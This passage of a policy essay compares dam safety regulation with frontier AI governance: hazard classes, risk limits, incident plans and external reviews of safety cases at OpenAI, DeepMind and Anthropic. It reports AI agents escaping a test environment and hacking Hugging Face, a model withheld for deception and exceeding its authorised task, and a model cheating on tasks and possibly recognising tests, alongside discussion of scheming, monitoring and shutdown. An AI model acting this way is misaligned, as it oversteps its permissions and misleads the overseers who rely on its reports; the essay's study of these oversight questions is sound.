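The size of the possible harm plays a smaller part. In the United States, one probable death puts a dam in the highest hazard class. For OpenAI's duties under EU and Californian law, its *Frontier Governance Framework* counts risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Its *Preparedness Framework* covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack on a hospital's computers that killed ten patients would fall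 below both frameworks' thresholds.

A closer equivalent to a hazard class would be based on how much harm could follow where the developer plans to use the model, assuming that the model has the dangerous ability and its safeguards fail. Any capable model open to the public would probably land in the top class, so the classes would be more informative for models with restricted access. Suppose one person in ten million would try to make a weapon. If a model had 500 million users, about 50 of them would try. If the developer instead gave access only to 2,000 researchers, who were as likely to try as anyone else, the chance of even one attempt would be about 1 in 5,000. The model would fall on the same side of a capability threshold in both cases because its ability would be the same.

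### Is there an inundation map for a model?

Because water runs downhill, engineers can map the area a flood would cover and count the houses in it before the flood happens. An AI model can cause harm in several ways, most of which aren't tied to a particular place.

Developers have begun to list how their models could lead to harm. OpenAI requires a report on safeguards to identify each way a given release could lead to severe harm and match it to a protection. Anthropic distinguishes people who misuse its products, people who steal the model, employees with privileged access, and the model itself acting inside the company. These lists resemble the first half of an inundation study, in which engineers work out where the water would go, but they don't identify who would be harmed.

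An engineered disease may put nearly everyone at risk, so a map of those at risk wouldn't help anyone plan an evacuation. Mapping is more promising for hacking. A developer that knows its model can break a certain program could find out which hospitals, banks and water companies run it and warn them first. Software makers would have to cooperate, and the list would be valuable to an attacker.

A map is best suited to a test environment. Seetharaman (2026) reported that in summer 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their testing area and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Before a test like this, engineers can list the systems an agent could reach if the barrier failed, along with each system's owner and a phone number. They would miss some, because an agent that reaches the open internet can go almost anywhere, but they would know whom to call about the nearest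 ones.

### Hazard creep after release

Houses built below a dam can raise its hazard class without any change to the dam. A released model can likewise become more dangerous while its weights stay the same. This can happen when someone connects it to laboratory equipment or a company's email, when outside programmers write software that lets it work for longer, or when its price drops and millions more people use it. As with the houses, another company often makes the change.

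OpenAI has the most explicit rule for this. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, it reassesses an existing model after a significant change in how people can use it, such as a major new feature or permission to retrain it, if the old reports no longer reasonably apply. For models under the EU Act, OpenAI must also update its published report if it has good reason to think the grounds for accepting the risk no longer hold, for example after a serious incident or new connections to other systems. Every six months, it considers whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It can skip an update if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable model is due within a month.

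The first exemption could allow hazard creep, because a model's abilities can stay the same while its number of users grows tenfold. The duty to act on new evidence should cover this, but only if someone at the company is watching for it.

Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover all the models it offers to the public, so they cover each one again every three to six months. Between reports, Anthropic must produce an extra analysis only when it has a new model that is significantly more capable or risky, not when an old one gains users or tools. More frequent checks can be less thorough. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six because staff had been favouring frequent tests over thorough ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists timetables for testing, including after release, among the features developers' policies share.

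Even the longest of these intervals compares well with American dam guidelines, which suggest reviewing a dam's class at least every five years. The EU's computation threshold, however, doesn't account for new users. The amount of computation used to train a model stays the same when more people use it, just as a dam's height stays the same when a town grows below it.

### Which number would an AI limit borrow?

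Classing a model by possible harm triggers duties but doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues propose that companies also set risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood of a stated harm. For example, a threshold might bar a model from raising the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They point out that nobody knows whether today's capability thresholds keep risk acceptable, because developers set them without first deciding how much risk to accept.

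A risk limit for AI could be based on figures from other industries. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear figures for a member of the public, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year, are already used for dams. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of an AI safety case includes its own numerical limit.

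Copying a risk limit from another industry is hard because each figure applies to a particular kind of exposure. A million copies of a model running day and night would run for nearly 9 billion hours a year. If each copy just met the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, there would still be about nine such failures a year.

The dam limits allow very different yearly chances of a disaster that kills 10 million people. If the only rule were that nobody's yearly risk of death should exceed 1 in 10,000, an 8% chance of the disaster each year would be allowed, because the average person would have a 1-in-800 chance of dying in it. The Bureau of Reclamation's current chart would allow a yearly chance of 1 in a million, and its older rule of 0.001 expected deaths a year would allow 1 in 10 billion. An AI developer could choose any of the three and say that it had followed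 dam safety practice.

### Are the estimates too unreliable?

The Frontier Model Forum objects that nobody can yet produce reliable risk estimates for AI. Aviation regulators have failure data and understand how aircraft fail. AI, by contrast, has little history, may fail in new ways, and interacts with society in ways that are hard to model. The Forum regards capability thresholds as an effective compromise for now.

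Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator allows a model to add 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack, and that 20 groups attempt one each year. The model may then add no more than 1 in 2 million to each group's chance of success. If safeguards stop 99 in 100 groups from getting useful help, the model may add up to 1 in 20,000 for a group that gets through. Even this larger difference is too small to detect in a trial with a few hundred volunteers.

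Koessler and colleagues largely accept this. They recommend using risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, and relying on those thresholds for decisions about particular models. They concede that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. But they argue that setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the result, that the risk was acceptable all along. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the limit.

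Dam agencies can use rough risk estimates because their risk limits are advisory and a written argument can override them. This partly answers the Forum's objection, which counts against automatically passing or failing a model on its risk estimate, but much less against using the estimate as a basis for discussion.

As with dams, experts' estimates can vary widely and still be enough to tell whether a model meets the risk limit. If the limit is 1 in a million a year and the estimates run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, even the lowest is 100 times the limit.

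The comparison with dams is limited, though, because an AI developer has a handful of models to rank, not hundreds, and no record of real catastrophes to check its totals against. Without that check, a company could easily cite an advisory limit when the result is favourable and dismiss it as unreliable otherwise.

Developers would also have to agree on what to count. Dam engineers count only the deaths a breach would add to those the flood would cause anyway. AI developers use a similar concept, marginal risk, but their baseline includes the risk from other companies' models. If ten companies release similar models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change little. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them, provided that it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.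 At Anthropic, a decision that relies heavily on an argument about marginal risk needs approval from the board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company.

A limit that applied to every developer would avoid the problem. OpenAI has called for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, with proof of adequate safeguards at each step, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). These would limit ability rather than risk, and OpenAI has not specified the exact threshold.

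### Lowering the reservoir

When a dam's risk looks too high, the owner can lower the reservoir while engineers investigate. An AI developer's nearest equivalent is to withhold a model.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. It did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one on staying within its authorised task and one on reporting what it had done, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

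Both tests measured how the model behaved, not what it could do. Behavior is closer to a dam's condition than to its hazard class, and a scheme based only on ability could have put GPT-6.1 Astra in the same class as the model before it. Comparison with a predecessor is a weak standard by itself, because a model can behave better than a bad predecessor and still be unsafe.

A model withheld from the public can still cause harm from inside the company. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased model played a key part in the Hugging Face attack, so a ban on release would not have prevented it. OpenAI's response to the attack was closer to drawing down a reservoir. The company stopped training new models for two weeks, added monitoring and isolated its test environments better. According to Constantin, the new monitoring uses about 20% more computing power, which OpenAI continually gives up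 much as a hydropower owner gives up electricity by keeping the water low.

OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra with fairly little disruption because no customer depended on it yet and GPT-6 Astra, which it could still sell, was only weeks old. A dam owner who drains a reservoir takes water from farms and towns that already use it. OpenAI's decision is therefore only modest evidence of what a developer would do if millions of people used the model or if it had no replacement to sell. No regulator ordered the decision. Anthropic has promised to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all the relevant competitors can make a strong case for their own safety. Otherwise it says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

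### Emergency plans and incident reports

Developers now have legal duties when something goes wrong. To meet them, OpenAI keeps an incident response plan that covers how staff judge an incident's severity, report it internally, contain it and look for its cause. Lawyers and staff then work out whether Californian or EU rules require a report to the authorities. The Californian law, as passed in 2025, gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

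A dam's emergency action plan prepares local officials before an emergency, whereas an AI incident report usually reaches the government after the incident. An official who received a 24-hour warning about a model would have no equivalent of an inundation map and, in most cases, no agreed instructions to pass on.

Both kinds of plan depend on somebody noticing the problem. OpenAI can now stop a model's output in research runs within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). It trains models without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. The automatic stop matters more than the 35-second one, because OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack only a week after it happened.

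A developer can also stop only the copies of a model that it runs itself. Once it publishes the model's weights or someone steals them, it can't stop the copies that other people run.

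## Could an AI safety case be argued and reviewed as a dam's is?

AI developers still decide for themselves whether their safety arguments are good enough, but in 2026 outsiders examined several of these arguments in detail. Some worked only from published papers, and others spent weeks inside a company.

### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Proving that a model has no such aims is very hard, so DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm even if it had them. The argument has two premises:

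- To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth equal to the best humans' and situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and how people are using and watching it.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but doubts about them add up. For a reader who is 95% sure of each premise, the argument guarantees only 90% confidence in the conclusion. DeepMind supported the first premise with published research and its own analysis of how a model might do harm. It tested the second by giving the model tasks meant to require these abilities, and the model did badly.

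*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers examined this argument. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, which came to roughly four person-months. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise the reviewers relied on published documents. They read the case separately before discussing it, so that no one's first impression would influence the others. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the safety case writers' natural wish to confirm that it was safe.

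### What the reviewers found

The reviewers praised DeepMind for a clear main claim, thoughtful tests that anyone can reuse, and unusual openness about the argument's weak points. But they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it only as research.

DeepMind also hadn't defined "severe harm", and had written elsewhere that society should decide what counts as severe. The reviewers needed a definition, so they chose their own: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. This choice matters as much as the definition of failure did at Oroville.

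The case didn't describe the system or its setting either. The "model" could have been the language model alone or the language model with tools, long-term memory and filters. "Internal deployment" could have meant use by a few researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, including those who maintain Android and Search.

DeepMind did not give a justified period for which its safety case would remain valid. Barrett and colleagues consider this a fundamental problem because developers are working to improve some of the abilities that DeepMind argues the model lacks. For example, a model that understands its situation is a more useful assistant, whereas a dam's owner has no reason to weaken the rock under the spillway. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate the case.

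The reviewers most directly attacked the first premise, DeepMind's argument that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. They gave two counter-examples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases ordinary checks failed to stop a single bad change, so the harm required no stealth.

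Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so only CrowdStrike is a counter-example, but one is enough to refute such a broad premise. Both incidents were accidents, so DeepMind could narrow the premise to deliberate sabotage. Even then, a model that needed only one bad change to be accepted would not have to stay hidden for long.

The tests gave limited support to the second premise. The reviewers asked how much more likely the results would be if the model lacked an ability than if it had it. Suppose a model without stealth would fail the tests 95% of the time, and a stealthy one would fail 60% of the time, either on purpose or because the tests differ from real work. Someone who began 50% sure that the model lacked stealth would be only 61% sure after seeing it fail. The reviewers tried putting numbers on the real evidence but found the numbers too subjective to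 report. They instead described the results as moderate evidence that the model does badly on DeepMind's tasks and weak evidence that it lacks the abilities in real use.

They also wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments against relying on the safety case. In one, they criticized the tests, partly because DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately doing badly. In another, they criticized the comparison with human employees, since an AI system works faster, produces more than people can check, and may repeat one mistake across many copies. In the third, they argued that testing a finished product is never enough without evidence about how the company built it and how the company is run.

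Barrett and colleagues asked developers to give reviewers a description of the system and its users, the hazard analysis behind the case, and a list of its weakest parts. If information must stay secret, the developer should say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, if possible, show it to trusted reviewers. With closer contact, the team might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material before spending months on the review.

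None of this shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers held the case to the standard of a release decision, which DeepMind may not have meant it to meet, and they say its gaps are typical of the field. Their best objections required only a careful reading of the argument, but the reviewers could not check the test records or find out whether DeepMind had an unpublished hazard analysis.

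### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has had much better access at Anthropic. For its first review, in October 2025, METR saw an unredacted report, read a draft of the company's internal critique and interviewed key employees. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk that Claude Opus 4.6's own actions could contribute to a later catastrophe. For that review, Anthropic again provided the unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions.

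METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But it was uncertain about the supporting claim that the model couldn't hide bad aims from Anthropic's tests. The model might recognise that the test scenarios were artificial and behave well in them, and METR knew of some mildly misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR also thought Anthropic had little convincing evidence of what the model could not do.

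Much of that evidence came from a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model could become a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and five first answered that this was likely or already possible. Anthropic contacted those five, then counted them all as saying no and reported that none of the 16 believed it could happen. METR pointed out that employees might feel pressure to change an answer when only the worrying answers get a follow-up.

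METR re-examined the survey for its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). One of the five had never directly answered the question, so "none of the participants" was wrong. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 employees could therefore have thought the chance was 40% and still produced the result that Anthropic cited as evidence of very low risk. Anthropic also told them in the survey's introduction that it would use the survey to rule the ability in or out, and a heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".

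METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and months of public use in which nobody credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. A weak argument matters even when its conclusion is true, because the same argument may fail for the next model.

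The reviews led to changes in the documents. After the sabotage review, Anthropic revised its report enough for METR to withdraw two significant objections and six minor ones. METR also expected Anthropic to correct the survey result. The changes METR listed clarified or strengthened the written argument but did not alter the model or its safeguards.

Preparing for a review can also reveal problems before the reviewers have read anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August 2026, while collecting material to share with METR, staff found the records of the fourth break-in during the company's hacking tests. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other break-in as serious.

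### Inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise in testing advanced models and should hold no Anthropic shares. It also names SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

The first large result came on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and they held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

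It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

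This disagreement shows the value of private records. Anthropic's public report said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that gave a central estimate just below two and admitted that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public report was accurate, but it would have told readers more if it had said the factor was about two.

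The public can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say where redactions affected them.

Other companies have allowed similar work on a smaller scale. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR had more access and editorial independence than in earlier reviews.

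### Two proposals for a stronger system

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning such reviews into regular audits. An auditor would use confidential information to check a company's safety claims, and would examine its security, computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. The paper defines four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second requires more access and a view of the whole company, and is recommended as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

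Auditors would have to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a separate body would audit the auditors. Each finding would list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them no longer held. This is stricter than dam practice, where a wrong calculation can go uncorrected for ten years between comprehensive assessments. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR, so they have an interest in the idea, though they propose strong checks on people like themselves.

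Feakins and colleagues are more concerned with what there would be to audit. In traditional safety engineering, a team lists the hazards, estimates the risk of each, removes or reduces what it can, and records who accepted the remaining risk and why. The safety case then explains that work. Many AI safety cases skip the work and go straight to the explanation. Some attach test results to a claim with no argument for why the results support it.

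They also object to defining hazards only by catastrophic outcomes. Suppose training has given a model a slightly wrong goal. If that counts as a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage, nobody has to track it while it is small and easier to fix. They propose instead a running log of hazards, with an action assigned to each. Their worked example covers dangerous weapons knowledge and deceptive behaviour, with controls during development, at release and afterwards. It illustrates the form of a safety case well, but its evidence comes from published research on various models rather than one company's records, so it doesn't show that a developer could complete such a case.

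The two groups of critics may disagree about the value of arguing the opposite side. Feakins and colleagues note that British defence authorities considered and rejected "risk cases", which argue that a system is dangerous. The DeepMind review found its counter-cases useful, and these look similar. Part of the difference is that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, while a counter-case is meant to test one. Dam agencies might benefit from counter-cases too, since the Bureau of Reclamation asks its engineers to argue for a single recommendation.

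### What the law requires

The main laws on frontier AI encourage outside review more than they require it. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They may skip this if a model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if they search for suitable evaluators and find none. The evaluators test the model but aren't asked to judge the developer's whole argument. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so, and fine the developer. These powers are the closest equivalent to FERC's authority over dams, but the Act sets no regular schedule for using them.

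California's law, as passed in 2025, makes large developers publish their approach to outside assessment and say how far outsiders were involved in assessing each new frontier model. A developer can comply by saying that no outsiders were involved. An earlier draft required audits, but legislators dropped the requirement. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. Companies went further in a 2026 White House accord on superintelligence. According to Anthropic, they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a pledge doesn't give an auditor any right to enter.

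The table compares FERC's system with the most thorough AI review so far.

| | FERC's dam reviews | METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Inspection of the dam, and original design and construction records in the deeper reviews | Internal data, a private risk report and about fifteen interviews |
| Pay | The owner pays | No fee, but free use of Anthropic's models |
| Power to compel | FERC can order repairs, fine the owner or revoke its licence | None beyond what Anthropic has agreed to |
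| Repeat interval | Every five years, with a deeper review every ten | No interval set by law |
| Expertise | A lead engineer with a licence and ten years' experience, plus any specialists the dam needs | Experience of testing AI models, with no licence or official standard |

METR compares well on access and pay, and its reviews have been far more frequent than a dam's. The large gap is in the power to compel disclosure. A dam owner that told FERC it could not provide an unredacted report could lose its licence. In November 2026 a committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company that it could not provide the unredacted report, and accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify.

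Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't independent either. Some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR discloses, and it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The engineers who certified the dam at Brumadinho needed the mine owner's business, whereas METR needs Anthropic's permission to see anything. Needing that permission could make METR reluctant to offend the company, though it published the embarrassing details of the survey while Anthropic still had a veto.

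### A finding in the dam form

The table rewrites the March 2026 finding on Opus 4.6 in the form a dam safety case uses, with risk and confidence stated separately. The evidence comes from METR's review. METR did not give a confidence rating in this form, so the one in the table is inferred from its comments.

| Part of the case | Opus 4.6, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model is very unlikely to help cause a catastrophe through sabotage |
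| Evidence for | Anthropic's tests found no dangerous, consistent aims. The model has limited ability to carry out long, complex plans. Weeks of public use passed without a major incident |
| Evidence against | The model may recognise tests. It cheated in more than 10% of runs on one set of long software tasks. The limits on its abilities rest mainly on a survey of 16 people |
| Risk | Very low but not negligible, with no agreed limit to compare it with |
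| Confidence | Low, because the model might be able to hide bad aims from the tests |
| Next steps | Measure how often the model recognises tests and whether it then behaves differently. Extend monitoring of its coding work at Anthropic from 10% to nearly all |

In the dam agencies' grid, a low risk with low confidence usually calls for more data and a new estimate, so "very low" alone is not enough reason to stop assessing the risk. The engineers who use that grid also know which side of the limit a dam is on. Anthropic and METR had no agreed limit, so they could agree on "very low" while having different probabilities in mind.

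The next steps follow from the low confidence. If Opus 4.6 turned out to recognise most tests and behave differently in them, Anthropic's assessment would be much less convincing. The case would then depend more on monitoring, which covered only a tenth of that work. A developer can therefore see in advance which result would change its decision, as a dam team does before it pays for drilling.

The incident that Anthropic discovered in August had happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Before that discovery, METR had given weight to the lack of major incidents in public use. There had still been none, because the break-in happened during a test, but it showed that a serious event could go unnoticed in the company's own records for seven months. A team using the dam form would have had good reason to lower its confidence even if it left the risk at "very low", a change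 that a single overall verdict can't record.

### Can reviewers keep up?

Reviews have so far lagged behind model releases. METR finished its sabotage review three weeks after receiving the report, when the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks. METR's May review did not apply to Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos Preview. The November finding that a threshold may have been crossed concerned models from nearly four months earlier. A dam review that takes months is still useful when it ends, because the dam may stand for a century.

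Reviews could start sooner. A dam's board of consultants starts work alongside the designers, before the dam is finished. Reviewers inside an AI company could likewise study things that change slowly, such as how the company monitors its models, before the next model exists. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining such periodic studies with a new review after each major release or incident, and with automatic checks for changes in between. But some questions can be answered only with the finished model, and a developer that won't delay the release will get those answers late.

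The number of reviewers needed may not be the main obstacle. METR's eleven-week assessment took about six person-months. If four developers each published three risk reports a year, and each report needed four assessments of that size, the total would be 288 person-months, or 24 people working full time. Money could pay for that many, but it is harder to find people who understand the latest models and have no close ties to the companies, because most of that knowledge comes from working with the companies. People from other fields can do part of the job, since some of the DeepMind reviewers had never worked on a safety case and their team still found serious gaps.

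Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature. Financial auditors check accounts against settled rules, but nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and developers may be training models to do well on the available tests. If that is right, reviewers can offer only their own judgement, and others can't learn from it unless they see the evidence. Dam engineers review dams without settled methods for assessing internal erosion, but they can learn from a long public record of failures. AI reviewers lack such a record, so Cotra's point applies more strongly to AI.

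This makes secrecy a bigger problem. Some secrecy is reasonable, because details of how a company trains its models could help a rival or a criminal. Dam reports aren't fully public either, because they could help a saboteur, but FERC receives the whole report. AI companies could likewise give a regulator, or a second team of reviewers, everything the first team saw. At present the public has to trust METR's account of evidence that Anthropic chose to redact.

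Review could also become a formality. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely confirm a decision already made, and the consultants at Oroville copied passages from one report to the next. METR's spring reviews were more careful, and even reported a miscounted answer in a 16-person survey. But neither review rated any issue "critical", which METR defined as severe enough to make it disagree with the main conclusion. Two reviews are too few to show whether Anthropic's conclusions were sound or METR's standard for disagreeing was too high.
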